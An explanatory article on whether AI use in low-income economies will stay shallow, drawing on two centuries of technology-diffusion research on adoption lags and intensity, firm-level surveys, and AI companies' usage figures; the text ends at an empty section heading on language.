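# How deeply AI will be used in low-income economies: forecasts from the history of technology diffusion

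## What is the difference between AI spreading widely and AI spreading deeply?

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new technology from where people first used it to the rest of the world. Economists study it using yearly data for each country on such things as telephone lines, ships or electricity output. Artificial intelligence is at an early point in this process, mainly as generative AI, which includes programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that write text, make images or produce computer code on request. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that over two centuries new technologies reached poor countries with ever shorter delays, while the gap between poor and rich countries in how intensively they used them grew wider.

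To ask whether AI will go the same way, we need to separate three quantities that people call "adoption". The *adoption lag* is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first productive use in a country. *Breadth of use* is the share of a country's people or firms that use the technology. *Depth of use* is how much each user does with it, and how demanding the tasks are. If most adults in a country ask a chatbot a question every few weeks, AI has spread widely there but not deeply. If a few dozen software firms give it days of work and nobody else uses it, AI has spread deeply but not widely.

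Two more terms describe a whole country. *Intensity of use* is how much a country uses a technology, given its income, once the technology has arrived, so it covers both breadth and depth. The *ceiling* is the long-run level at which a country's use settles relative to other countries.

### Two countries on one curve

A diffusion curve plots a country's use of a technology over time. It usually starts low, climbs and then flattens. Comin and Mestieri build on an earlier finding that the curves of different countries have nearly the same shape and differ mainly in position. The curve shifts to the right if the technology arrives later and down if the country uses it less intensively. Their vertical axis is logarithmic (equal steps up multiply use by equal amounts), so a country with a lower curve uses a fixed fraction of what a country with a higher curve used the same number of years after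 the technology arrived.

In an invented example, countries A and B have the same population and income. A new tool reaches A at once and B a year later. In both countries, use grows to 10% of its final level one year after the tool arrives, then to 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. The final level is 100 units of use per 100 inhabitants in A and 40 in B.

| Years since invention | A | B | B, if it were late but had A's ceiling |
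|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 10 | 25 |
| 4 | 75 | 20 | 50 |
| 5 | 90 | 30 | 75 |
| 6 | 100 | 36 | 90 |
| 7 | 100 | 40 | 100 |

In year 2, A is 21 units ahead, and 15 of those come from B's late start. By year 7, B's lower ceiling accounts for the entire gap of 60. The effect of a delay ends after a few years, but a low ceiling continues to hold a country back every year.

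The two are also hard to tell apart early on. Someone who knows only that B has 4 units in year 2 can't say whether B is a year late and will level off low, or is even later but will reach 100. Comin, in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, points out that economists can estimate the final level without seeing the whole curve, because the curve has the same shape in every country. But they need to see enough of the curve to tell how it bends, and ChatGPT is only four years old.

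B's 40 units could come about in different ways. Of every 100 people, 40 might use the tool and get one unit each, or 20 might use it and get two each, the same as a user in A would get if half of A's people used it. The curve is the same height in both cases. But in the first case the problem is what people do with the tool, and in the second it is the 80 people who don't have it, so a government that treated one like the other would waste money.

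The example gave A and B equal incomes, which real countries seldom have. Rich people buy more of almost everything, so Comin and Mestieri remove the effect of income before they measure intensity. In their baseline calculation, demand for a technology rises in proportion to income, so a country with a tenth of another's income and a tenth of its telephones per head has the same intensity. A poor country has lower intensity than a rich one only if it uses less of the technology than its lower income would predict. A raw gap in use per head, the kind that AI companies publish, therefore isn't directly comparable with the historical estimates.

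In their model, a technology also keeps improving through new versions, called "vintages", and a country with a one-year lag gets every vintage a year late. This makes little difference for telephones. But AI companies replace their models several times a year, so a country can have had chatbots from the first week and still be using old models.

### From a free question to an agent at work

Deeper use of a telephone means more calls, but with AI the product itself changes as people use it more deeply. The forms of AI use can be roughly ranked from shallow to deep.

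The shallowest use of AI is occasional free chat, where someone types a question into a phone and reads the answer. Paid subscriptions come next. OpenAI's Plus plan, one of several it sells to individuals, costs $20 a month and gives automatic access to models that reason at length and to tools such as data analysis. Firms go further. Some buy accounts for their staff, and others connect a model to their own software through a programming interface, so that a clinic's records system might draft letters to patients who never see a chatbot. The deepest use is agents, systems in which a model works through a long task by itself, running other software, checking the results and correcting its mistakes. Programmers have adopted agents fastest. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that contributions associated with AI agents on GitHub, a code-sharing site,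 rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026.

People don't necessarily use AI deeply just because someone has paid for it. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that 19% of monthly users of the company's enterprise product have never tried data analysis, and 14% have never used a reasoning model. A cruder measure of depth is OpenAI's distinction between "asking", where the user wants information, and "doing", where the user wants the model to produce something or carry out a task. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as elsewhere.

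A finer unit is the token, a chunk of text that is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Models read and write in tokens, and AI companies generally charge by the token when a firm plugs a model into its software. Tokens also give a common measure for very different kinds of use. A one-line question and its answer may take a few hundred, while a long job by an agent can take millions. Some of these are reasoning tokens, which a model uses to work through a problem before it replies. According to *State of AI* by OpenRouter, a company that gives customers access to many firms' models, systems answered in a single pass until the full release of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. OpenAI counts reasoning tokens to gauge depth because harder questions generally use more of them, but the measure is imperfect, since a model can also use many tokens on a badly put question.

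AI models usually run on computers that belong to the AI company or its partners. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose maker publishes its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download the model and keep running it, even if the maker later raises its prices or leaves the country. Somebody still has to provide the computer. The biggest open-weight models need expensive servers, while small ones can run on a laptop or phone. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank publication, recommend "Small AI" for poor countries, such as farming apps that identify a crop disease from a photograph and do the core analysis on the phone. The large AI companies' statistics may not count this kind of use, so they could understate AI use in places with poor connections.

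### What people mean by "intensity"

Most of the confusion about AI in poor countries comes from sources that use the same few words for different measurements.

Comin and Mestieri estimate intensity from the height of the diffusion curve. Their measure includes breadth, because it partly reflects how many producers use the technology. It also reflects whatever makes the technology costlier or less useful in a given country, such as interest groups that get the government to restrict it or, in the case of cars, a lack of roads.

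Microsoft's report uses "intensity of use" to mean the number of countries where more than 30% of working-age people use AI, which is closer to breadth alone. The underlying measure is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the period. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft estimate this share for 147 economies from the company's own usage data. The measure counts someone who asked a single question in three months the same as a programmer who runs agents all day.

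OpenAI's main measure of depth is the number of reasoning tokens per active Plus subscriber, which leaves out everyone who doesn't pay. OpenAI acknowledges that $20 a month is a larger share of a low income, so subscribers in a poor country are probably keener users than the average resident. A country could rank near the top with one subscriber for every thousand people. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) instead defines depth as how many messages a person sends compared with their first four weeks, and "breadth" as how many of 53 kinds of task that person has tried. Neither measures what share of a country uses ChatGPT.

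Some averages combine how many people use AI with how much each person uses it. OpenAI also ranks countries by messages per resident, which rises when more people join or when the same people write more. This is closer to what economists call intensity than OpenAI's other measures are, but it isn't corrected for income, and it counts a quick question the same as a request to build a website. Mahler and colleagues use ChatGPT visits per internet user, which separates the effect of being offline from the effect of being online but uninterested. That choice makes a large difference in the poorest countries. Where 23% of people are online, the figure per internet user is more than four times the figure per resident.

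### Which countries are low-income economies

That 23% is the average for low-income economies, the poorest of the World Bank's four income groups. The Bank sorts countries each July by gross national income per person, which is the total income of a country's residents divided by their number. Under the current limits, listed in Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), a country is low-income if its 2025 figure was $1,175 or less, lower-middle-income up to $4,635 and upper-middle-income up to $14,375.

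The World Bank's *Low income* page lists 25 economies with a combined 767 million people. Twenty-one are in Sub-Saharan Africa: Burkina Faso, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, the Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Madagascar, Malawi, Mali, Mozambique, Niger, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Uganda. The other four are Afghanistan, North Korea, Syria and Yemen. Several are at war or have been recently, and in North Korea the state decides who may go online, so one explanation is unlikely to fit them all.

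The "Global South" in company reports is much larger than the group of low-income economies. Microsoft reports that 27.5% of working-age people use AI in its Global North, 15.4% in its Global South and 17.8% worldwide. Those figures are consistent only if the South has about four fifths of the world's working-age people, so it must include China and India. The World Bank classes China and Brazil as upper-middle-income, and India, Nigeria and Kenya as lower-middle-income. Low-income economies have only around 12% of the South's population. In Microsoft's Global South, 88.9% of people have electricity and 65.7% use the internet, compared with 48.8% and 23% in low-income economies. An average for the South mostly reflects middle-income Asia, and it can rise for years while AI use barely changes in low-income countries such as Chad.

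The list of low-income countries also changes, sometimes for reasons other than rising incomes. Togo left it in July 2026 mainly because a census had cut the estimate of its population by 11.7%, which raised its estimated income per person (World Bank, *Who moves up and why?*, 2026). Ethiopia, with more than 130 million people, was unclassified the year before and is now back on the list. A comparison of AI use in low-income countries across those two years is therefore partly a comparison of different countries, unless it uses the same list for both.

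## What do two centuries of technology data show about delay and intensity?

Economists who studied diffusion in the twentieth century usually counted adopters. Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn, for example, tracked the share of corn land in American states that farmers had planted with the new seed. Measuring such shares requires surveys of individual farms or firms, which exist for few technologies and few countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) instead used figures that governments and industries have recorded for much longer, such as tonnes of steel, numbers of telephones and freight carried by rail. They estimated when 15 technologies arrived in 166 countries and found that, on average, a technology arrived 45 years after its invention. Differences in this delay accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between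 countries.

That work quantified delay. *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2010) added intensity of use, again using 15 technologies. Comin and Mestieri published the fullest version in a journal in 2018, covering 25 technologies and 139 countries.

The 25 technologies come from a database of 104 that Comin and Hobijn built from historical statistics. Comin and Mestieri kept those with data on a broad range of rich and poor countries and on the early years of diffusion. The oldest is the mule spindle, a cotton-spinning machine from 1779, and the newest is the internet, which they date to 1983. The figures measure output for some technologies, such as tonnes of steel from electric arc furnaces, and equipment for others, such as the number of computers. The basic unit is one technology in one country, and there are 1,841 such pairs. Only nine countries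 have figures for all 25 technologies.

Their "Western" group has 17 countries, including Japan, Australia and New Zealand. The "non-Western" group includes all the others, from the East Asian Tigers to the poorest countries of Africa.

### How one curve gives both a delay and an intensity

With their chosen parameter values filled in, and leaving out the error, the equation for how much of a technology a country uses in a given year is:

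log(use) = economy-wide term + country-technology term + log(GDP) + g × year + b × [0.3 × log(years since arrival) − 0.7 × log(GDP per head)]

- log(GDP) is there because bigger economies use more of everything. Its coefficient is one, so use doubles when GDP doubles, other things equal.
- GDP per head stands in for wages. It takes labour to run a technology, and 0.7 is labour's share of the cost. Where wages are high the technology's services cost more, and people buy less of them.
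- g × year is the steady improvement that new versions bring, which Comin and Mestieri assume is equally fast everywhere.
- The log of years since arrival puts the bend in the curve. Each new version widens the range that producers can choose from, and the early additions help most.
- b measures how strongly buyers respond when a technology's services become cheaper. It averages about 4.6 where the figures count output and would be about 3.6 where they count machines.
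- The economy-wide term covers whatever makes a country better or worse at using all technologies in a given decade.
- The country-technology term is a constant for, say, tractors in Kenya. It contains the intensity of use.

The adoption lag enters the equation only through the logarithm of years since arrival. A logarithm rises quickly and then flattens, and the lag can be estimated only from this bend. With b at 4.6, this term adds annual growth of roughly 1.4 divided by the number of years since arrival, which is 14% after ten years, 4.6% after thirty and 1.4% after a hundred.

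Suppose that in 1930, after removing the effects of income and the common trend, use of some technology is growing by 14% a year in one country and by 4.6% in another. The technology must have reached the first country around 1920 and the second around 1900. Data from 2000 alone would show growth of 1.7% and 1.4%, and ordinary noise would hide the difference.

An earlier version of the 2010 paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), gives a real example using merchant steam and motor ships. The American series is already fairly flat when the data begin, Argentina's is steeper and Japan's is steeper still. The equation converts those slopes into arrival dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Inventors patented the steamboat in the United States in 1788, so the American lag is 25 years. These dates are the ones that best fit the shape of each curve,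 not records of the first ship, and a noisy series can produce implausible dates. For postal mail, a tenth of the estimated lags in Comin and Mestieri's data are about minus five years or lower, which would mean that the countries adopted it before it was invented.

Comin and Mestieri measure intensity from the vertical gap between two countries' curves once both have flattened, which is the difference in their country-technology terms. They divide this gap by b, make a small correction for late arrival, and express the result relative to the Western average for the same technology.

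The first round of estimation finds g and b for each technology using data from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest and probably the cleanest records. Germany replaces any of the three that lacks early data. The second round holds g and b fixed and estimates the remaining parameters, about 2,500 of them, for all countries together.

### The estimates

The average adoption lag is 42 years, but a tenth of the estimates are 8 years or less and a tenth are 82 or more. Intensity varies almost as much. A country at the 90th percentile has eight times the intensity of one at the 10th.

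| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | Average intensity (West = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Harvesters | 1912 | 36 | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |
| All 25 technologies | | 42 | 47% |

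These averages include the Western countries. Comin and Mestieri fitted separate trends for Western and non-Western countries, relating the lag to the year a technology was invented. The lag falls by 1.06% for each later year of invention outside the West and by 0.76% within it. For a technology invented in 1820, the fitted lag is 79 years outside the West and 37 within it. For one invented in 1983, the fitted lags are 14 and 11 years, so the gap narrows from 42 years to about three.

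The gap in intensity between Western and non-Western countries, unlike the gap in delay, is wider for newer technologies. Non-Western intensity relative to the West falls by 0.5% with each later year of invention. On the fitted line, it is 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 and 24% for one invented in 1983.

The trend in lags fits the data much better than the trend in intensity. A technology's year of invention explains 41% of the variation in how late it reached non-Western countries such as Ghana and Peru, but only 11% of the variation in how heavily people there went on to use it.

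### What an intensity of 47% means

The intensity parameter measures productivity, so 47% does not mean half as many machines. In the model, a country with an intensity of 47% gets as much out of a technology as if each unit of labour and equipment it used were 47% as productive as in the West, for reasons specific to that technology.

The effect on quantities is much bigger, because buyers respond strongly to cost. A 1% higher intensity raises a technology's output by about 4.6%. If two countries differed only in that one had 47% of the other's intensity in railways, it would carry about 3% as much rail traffic. For computers, which are measured by the number of machines, the figure is about 7%.

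Gaps that large are rarer than the 47% average might suggest, because countries also differ in other ways. Low intensity in many technologies lowers productivity across the economy, and therefore wages. Lower wages make the technologies cheaper to operate, which raises their use relative to GDP. In the extreme case of 47% intensity in every technology, a country would use exactly as much of each one per dollar of GDP as the West does, but its GDP per head would be about a third of the Western level.

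The wage term also lowers a poor country's intensity relative to a rich one's. A country with a tenth of another's income per head and a tenth of its telephones per head has as many telephones per dollar of GDP, so the two would have the same intensity if demand depended on income alone. But because its labour is cheap, the poorer country should have more telephones than that, so its intensity is about 20% of the richer country's before any adjustment for economy-wide efficiency.

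A smaller problem is that Comin and Mestieri give the 47% in their introduction as the figure for non-Western countries, but their results show that it is the average of all 1,189 usable estimates. Of those, 306 are for Western countries and average 100% by construction, so the other 883 must average about 36%.

The parameter combines breadth and depth, so a low figure for cars in some country could mean few drivers or short journeys. Comin and Hobijn split their own measures of use into the share of workers who use a technology and the amount each of them uses, but noted that the two can't be separated in the historical data.

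### From diffusion to income

Comin and Mestieri then asked how much of the income gap between countries these differences could produce. They built a model economy in which all technologies enter production in the same way. In the model, the world's best technology improves fast enough to raise incomes by 0.2% a year until 1765, the year they assign to James Watt's steam engine, and by 2% a year after that. Western countries and the rest of the world differ only in their lags and intensities, which follow the fitted trends.

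In the model, the West's income in 1820 is 2.5 times that of the rest, compared with 1.9 times in the historical estimates of the economist Angus Maddison. By 2000 the simulated gap has grown by a factor of 2.95 and the actual gap by a factor of 3.9, so the model reproduces about 75% of the widening. Comin and Mestieri's 2013 working paper put the share at 80%. In 2000 the West's simulated income is 7.4 times that of the rest, close to the actual 7.2, but this is partly luck, because the simulated gap starts too wide and then widens too little.

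They then ran the model with one or both factors frozen.

| What changes after 1765 | Widening of the income gap, 1820–2000 |
|---|---|
| Faster invention only; lags and intensities frozen | 2.1-fold |
| Lags shrink; intensities frozen | almost none |
| Intensities diverge; lags frozen | 3.5-fold |
| Both change | 2.95-fold |
| Maddison's data | 3.9-fold |

When adoption lags and intensities both stay constant in the simulation, the non-Western economy starts to benefit from the Industrial Revolution about 80 years after the West, and that delay alone doubles the gap between them. When lags shrink but intensities stay constant, the gap grows by 16% up to 1900, half of the 32% in the full simulation. This is the basis for saying that lags explain half of the nineteenth century's divergence, but that share refers to the simulated divergence, which is smaller than the actual one.

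In the model, shrinking adoption lags in the twentieth century would by themselves have narrowed the income gap between rich and poor countries almost to its 1820 size by 2000. The gap widened instead, entirely because intensities diverged.

The simulation also matches regional growth fairly well, though it overstates growth in Africa, home to most low-income economies. African incomes rose by 0.90% a year between 1913 and 2000, compared with 1.06% in the simulation.

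The model's fit to income is weaker evidence than it may seem, because income data also go into the estimates. Comin and Mestieri stress that they estimated lags and intensities from data on individual technologies, without constraining them to match income growth, but GDP per head enters through the wage term. In the earlier example, a country with a tenth of Western income uses as much of every technology per dollar of GDP as the West does. The wage term gives that country an intensity of 20%, and putting 20% into the model economy produces a tenth of Western income, which is the figure used to estimate the intensity.

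The same arithmetic affects the trend. Non-Western incomes fell further behind Western ones over the period, which by itself lowers measured intensity for newer technologies. If use per dollar of GDP had stayed the same relative to the West, the fall in relative income between 1820 and 2000 would have cut measured intensity by at most about 60%, compared with a total estimated decline of 56% between technologies of 1820 and 1983. The true contribution of falling relative income must be smaller, since the records for old technologies also run well into the twentieth century, and the economy-wide term should absorb some of the effect. But leaving that term out hardly changed the estimates, so it may not absorb much.

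This makes the income simulation a weaker test of the diffusion estimates than it looks, and none of the published robustness checks removes the wage term. The parameter is still meaningful. If a country with very cheap labour uses no more of a technology per dollar of GDP than Switzerland does, something is probably holding it back.

### How much the results depend on the method

Comin and Mestieri re-estimated the trends under seven changes to their method. The figures below are percentage changes for each later year of invention.

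| Change to the method | Lag, West | Lag, elsewhere | Relative intensity, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | −0.76 | −1.06 | −0.50 |
| Each country's curve may bend differently | −0.59 | −1.01 | −0.65 |
| Five income groups instead of two | −0.84 | −1.09 | −0.54 |
| No economy-wide term | −0.80 | −1.11 | −0.54 |
| Demand may rise faster than income | −0.69 | −1.04 | −0.44 |
| Ease of switching between versions estimated, not assumed | −0.84 | −1.12 | −0.89 |
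| Years of obsolescence left out | −0.69 | −1.11 | −0.41 |
| No correction of intensity for late arrival | n/a | n/a | −0.37 |

In every version, adoption lags fall faster outside the West, by similar amounts. The gap in intensity also widens in every version, but the rate ranges from 0.37% to 0.89% a year. Over a century, non-Western countries would lose about 30% of their intensity relative to the West at the lowest rate and about 60% at the highest.

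The most important assumption is that all countries' curves bend alike, since the lag estimates depend on it entirely. When Comin and Mestieri let the bend vary by country, they couldn't reject a common bend in 94% of cases. That is about what you would expect from a 5% test if the curves really were alike, but also from series too short or noisy to reject anything, so I wouldn't rely on it heavily. The better evidence is that the new lag estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the old ones. For intensity, the correlation was 0.80.

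The baseline also assumes that demand for a technology rises only in proportion to GDP. If people spend a growing share of their money on cars and telephones as they get richer, a poor country would use less of them relative to its GDP simply because it is poor, and the baseline would count that as low intensity. Using the same three rich countries, Comin and Mestieri estimated that a 1% rise in income raises demand by between 1.58% and 1.99%, depending on the era of the technology. With those values the divergence slows to 0.44% a year, and the simulated income gap widens 2.62-fold, which is 67% of the actual widening. The finding is therefore weaker but still holds, provided that demand in poor countries such as Mali responds to income as it once did in rich countries such as France.

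A harder question is whether intensity has been sliding steadily or dropped once. Comin and Mestieri considered a single break around 1860 and kept the steady trend because it fitted better. The comparison they give in numbers is for a break in 1913, which explains 2% of the variation against 11% for the trend, so it doesn't settle the matter for 1860. Simple averages of their own estimates look more like a drop than a slide:

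- The seven technologies from 1855 or earlier average 72% of Western intensity.
- The ten from 1876 to 1912 average 40%.
- The eight from 1931 onwards average 53%, or 46% without transplants and heart surgery, for which at most 24 countries have usable estimates.

These figures are rough because each average covers a different mix of countries. But the gaps are widest for telephones, cars, tractors and harvesters, and the decline doesn't continue among technologies of the past century. If the decline was a single drop, newer technologies would face a large shortfall in poor countries but not a growing one, which matters when extending the record to AI. It matters less for past incomes, since the simulated income gap still widens 2.63-fold when a break replaces the trend.

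Splitting the world into only two groups is a minor problem for the estimates, because dividing the non-Western countries into four income bands hardly changed them. But the headline trends still describe the average non-Western country, so 0.5% a year is not an estimate for low-income economies in particular.

The missing estimates are a bigger worry for those economies. Comin and Mestieri discarded 35% of their country-technology pairs because the implied arrival date was too long before the invention or the estimate of the lag was too imprecise. Most of the implausibly early dates came from series that begin after the curve has stopped bending. Comin and Hobijn also lost about a third of their estimates and found two further causes. Some series were too noisy to show a bend, and in some African countries that had gone through decolonisation or civil war, the curve bent the wrong way, with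 use speeding up over time.

So the lost estimates aren't a random sample, and there was little data to begin with. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, lists which of 31 technologies each country has data for. The average advanced economy has data for about 30, the average African country for 12, and Burundi for 8. If war and upheaval also depress the use of technology, as seems likely, the surviving estimates make the poorest countries look somewhat better than they are.

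### What a re-estimate found

Fink and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer data, adding solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. They found an average lag of 41 years and an average intensity of 53%, or 44% for developing economies alone. For technologies invented before 1990, relative intensity in developing economies falls by 0.29% for each later year of invention. This decline is a little over half as fast as the one Comin and Mestieri found.

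The downward trend disappears when mobile networks are included. But the network figures count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so they are a poor measure of use.

Estimates for some technologies changed a lot between the two studies. The estimated average intensity for fertilizer rose from 38% to 95%, while the number of countries with usable estimates fell from 92 to 20. The estimate for tractors rose from 30% to 57%, and those for telephones and the internet barely changed. Fink and colleagues could use only 57% of their pairs. Estimates for a single technology are evidently fragile, so averages over many technologies are safer to rely on.

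It isn't a fully independent check either, because they used the same equation and much of the same historical data, and they thank Comin for comments. Their results show that the pattern holds with new data and a different team, but a fault in the equation, such as the circularity in the wage term, would affect their results too.

Studies that compare raw levels of use, without the equation, often find convergence. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4% a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925. In *Technology and Development*, Kenny and Yang (2022) extended the same database, measuring use mostly per head. They found strong convergence in consumer technologies and weaker, partial convergence in those that firms use for production.

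The gap in each technology can narrow even as intensity of use diverges. The part of a gap that comes from a late start closes with time, but Comin and Mestieri compare the levels at which adoption curves flatten, from one technology to the next. A country can close most of its initial gap in telephones and later most of its gap in computers, yet settle further below the West in computers than in telephones.

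None of this work identifies why intensity diverged, and Comin and Mestieri say they don't intend to explain it. They define the parameter as the combined effect of everything specific to a country and a technology, so it can't be faulted for omitting a factor, but it doesn't identify a mechanism either. They briefly examined whether newer technologies differ in kind from older ones and found no correlation between a technology's date of invention and the amount of capital it requires. They reached similar conclusions about whether its products can be traded and whether it has many uses across the economy.

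## Why do poorer economies use the same technologies less, and does the gap close with time?

Country totals show how much less Senegal uses computers than South Korea, but the reasons lie inside firms. *Bridging the Technological Divide* (Cirera, Comin and Cruz, 2022) analyses interviews conducted between 2019 and 2021 at more than 13,000 establishments in 11 countries. Only two of these countries, Burkina Faso and Malawi, are low-income economies. The sample excludes businesses with fewer than five workers and, except in Senegal, informal businesses, so it describes the better-equipped part of each economy.

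### Owning a technology and relying on it

Cirera and colleagues broke each firm's work into tasks, such as bookkeeping, quality control or storing a harvest, whereas most surveys ask whether a firm has a computer or an internet connection. For each task, they listed the possible methods from most basic to most advanced. Interviewers asked which methods the firm used and which it used most. The answers give each firm a score from 1 (most basic) to 5 (most advanced) on each task.

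The two questions get very different answers. The table below covers administration (accounts, finance and staff records) at firms with computers in eight of the countries.

| Method | Firms that use it at all | Firms that use it most |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 66% | 20% |
| Standard software, such as Excel | 88% | 48% |
| Mobile apps | 22% | 1% |
| Specialised software | 49% | 21% |
| Enterprise resource planning (one system for a firm's accounts, orders and stock) | 21% | 11% |

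A fifth of these firms have a computer but still do most of their paperwork by hand. The gap between using a technology and depending on it is widest for mobile apps, which more than a fifth of firms use and almost none depend on. A survey that recorded only whether firms use a technology at all would count all these firms as adopters. The eight countries include South Korea but not Burkina Faso or Malawi, so the share of firms that work mainly by hand is probably higher in low-income economies.

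A second reason for the gap is that poor countries have few firms of this kind. South Korea and Kenya each have around 50 million people, but the most advanced fifth of South Korean firms outnumber all of Kenya's formal firms with five or more workers by almost two to one. Even if all those Kenyan firms used technology as much as South Korea's best firms do, Kenya as a whole would still use much less than South Korea, because most Kenyans work elsewhere.

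### What holds firms back

Larger firms use better methods. Almost all firms with 100 or more workers use computers and the internet, compared with fewer than three quarters of those with 5 to 19. Fixed costs are a likely reason. Choosing an accounting system, typing in the old records and training a clerk takes about as much effort for 20 invoices a month as for 2,000, and poor countries have many firms with only a few invoices.

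Infrastructure explains less than one might expect. Cirera and colleagues compared firms in Senegal at different distances from the nodes of the national internet backbone. Doubling the distance cut the chance that a firm was online by 5 percentage points, from an average of 47%. They then used distance to estimate the effect of being online. Firms that got online because they were near a node took up more advanced methods for general tasks such as administration and sales. But there was no clear effect on the methods firms relied on most, or on the core work of their industry, such as sewing or food processing. Nodes tend to be in places with other advantages, which the analysis may not fully remove, but that would make the internet's effect look bigger than it is.

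Management is harder to measure, and the best evidence comes from an experiment. David Atkin and colleagues gave makers of leather footballs a free method of cutting the leather that wasted less of it. Few firms adopted it. Cutters were paid by the piece, and the new method slowed them down at first, so they earned less while the owner got the savings. When the researchers paid some workers to show that they had learned the method, more firms adopted it.

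Many managers also don't know they are behind. Firms with low scores rated themselves well above their actual level, especially when they compared themselves with others in their own country. Of the firms that had never hired an outside consultant, 67% said they didn't need one.

More than 40% of small and medium-sized firms said competition would make them upgrade their technology. Over 60% of all firms named weak or uncertain demand as an obstacle, and lack of skills and know-how was the second most common answer. Only 20% to 25% named finance or poor infrastructure. But finance probably matters more to small firms, which have about a 22% chance of getting a loan for machines or software, compared with 38% for large firms.

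The book mentions cheap labour only in passing, but it may matter as much as any factor above. Suppose a program costs $20 and saves a clerk ten hours each month. Where clerks earn $15 an hour, the firm gains $130 a month. Where they earn $1 an hour, the firm loses $10, so the manager is right to keep using a paper ledger.

In Comin and Mestieri's equation, low wages raise the predicted use of a technology because they make it cheaper to operate. That is reasonable for a railway, which needs staff, but less so for a machine designed to replace staff. Poor countries will buy fewer of those machines than the equation predicts, and the shortfall will show up in the estimates as low intensity. This may partly explain why harvesters have one of the lowest estimated intensities, at 24% of the Western level.

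Apart from the Senegalese internet study and the football experiment, nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Firms with graduate managers, bank loans and foreign customers score higher, but a well-run firm would tend to have all three and better software too. Low use is sometimes a mistake, but not always. In Kenya, Esther Duflo, Michael Kremer and Jonathan Robinson found that few farmers used fertilizer even when it was profitable and came with free delivery, and they blamed behavioural biases. Tavneet Suri later estimated how much individual Kenyan farmers would gain from hybrid maize, and found that most of those who didn't plant it would have gained little.

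### Which causes carry over to AI

Of the barriers that slowed earlier technologies in poorer economies, lack of finance applies least to AI. A farmer may need a loan to buy a harvester, but a firm can start using AI on a phone it already owns. Weak management, weak competition and small firm size apply almost unchanged, since someone still has to decide which work to give a model and check the results, and a shop with no rivals has little reason to make the effort. Early figures show a similar gap between richer and poorer economies. According to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, 23% of India's formal firms use AI in some way, compared with 43% in the United States, and Indian firms are even further behind in advanced uses.

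Lack of power and connectivity mainly limits the breadth of AI use. In low-income economies, 23% of people are online, and the rest can't reach a chatbot that runs in a distant data centre. Mahler and colleagues calculate that a 5-gigabyte mobile package costs more than 15% of the average person's budget in these countries, and nearly half of what is left after food. Typed questions use very little data, so this cost is a bigger obstacle to getting online, and to working with images and video, than to asking another typed question.

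Unreliable internet access can limit how deeply firms use AI. In March 2024, faults in four undersea cables caused major internet outages in 10 African countries, according to *Connect, adopt, absorb*, from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. A firm that uses a chatbot only to polish emails can cope with losing it for a week, but it would be foolish to run its stock control on an AI agent that could go offline for that long.

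Low-income countries have under 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity, but this matters less than it seems because, as Mahler and colleagues point out, people can use AI that runs on computers abroad.

Most Africans who are online connect through mobile networks, while Europeans also have fixed broadband. A phone is fine for asking a question but poor for supervising an agent working through a set of spreadsheets. The firm survey gives some reason to worry about this, since mobile apps were the method firms were most likely to have without depending on it.

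A lack of skills could limit the use of AI either more or less than it limited the use of earlier digital technologies. In 2023, fewer than 5% of people in low-income countries had basic digital skills such as using email, searching the web or paying online. A chatbot accepts ordinary language, including speech, so it requires fewer of these skills than a spreadsheet does. But users also need to know enough about the subject to spot a wrong answer.

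The kind of work people do is probably the hardest obstacle to overcome. More than half of workers in low-income economies farm, and many others sell from stalls or small shops, while current AI mainly helps with reading, writing, calculating and programming. In middle-income countries, IT workers and teachers account for nearly three quarters of AI use, according to Mahler and colleagues. A farmer who asks AI about a diseased leaf may save the crop, but will ask only a few times a season and spend as long weeding as before. Estimates of how much work AI could affect usually start from the tasks Americans do in each occupation, so they overstate its potential effect in poor countries, where a clerk may have no computer.

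Scarce local data is a related problem. A model trained on little data about Malawi's soils, laws or prices gives users there vaguer answers, so they have less reason to return to it.

By the arithmetic above, cheap labour greatly weakens the case for using AI in clerical work. It does not weaken the case for using AI for expert advice, because doctors, agronomists and lawyers are scarce in low-income economies, and for many people the alternative to AI advice is no advice. Deep use might therefore appear in clinics and farm extension services before it appears in offices, which would be the reverse of the pattern in rich countries.

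The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) is far more hopeful. It suggests that AI could deliver a century of development in ten years if governments quickly fix the shortfalls in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. That is a demanding condition, because those gaps have been the slowest to close.

### How much does language matter?

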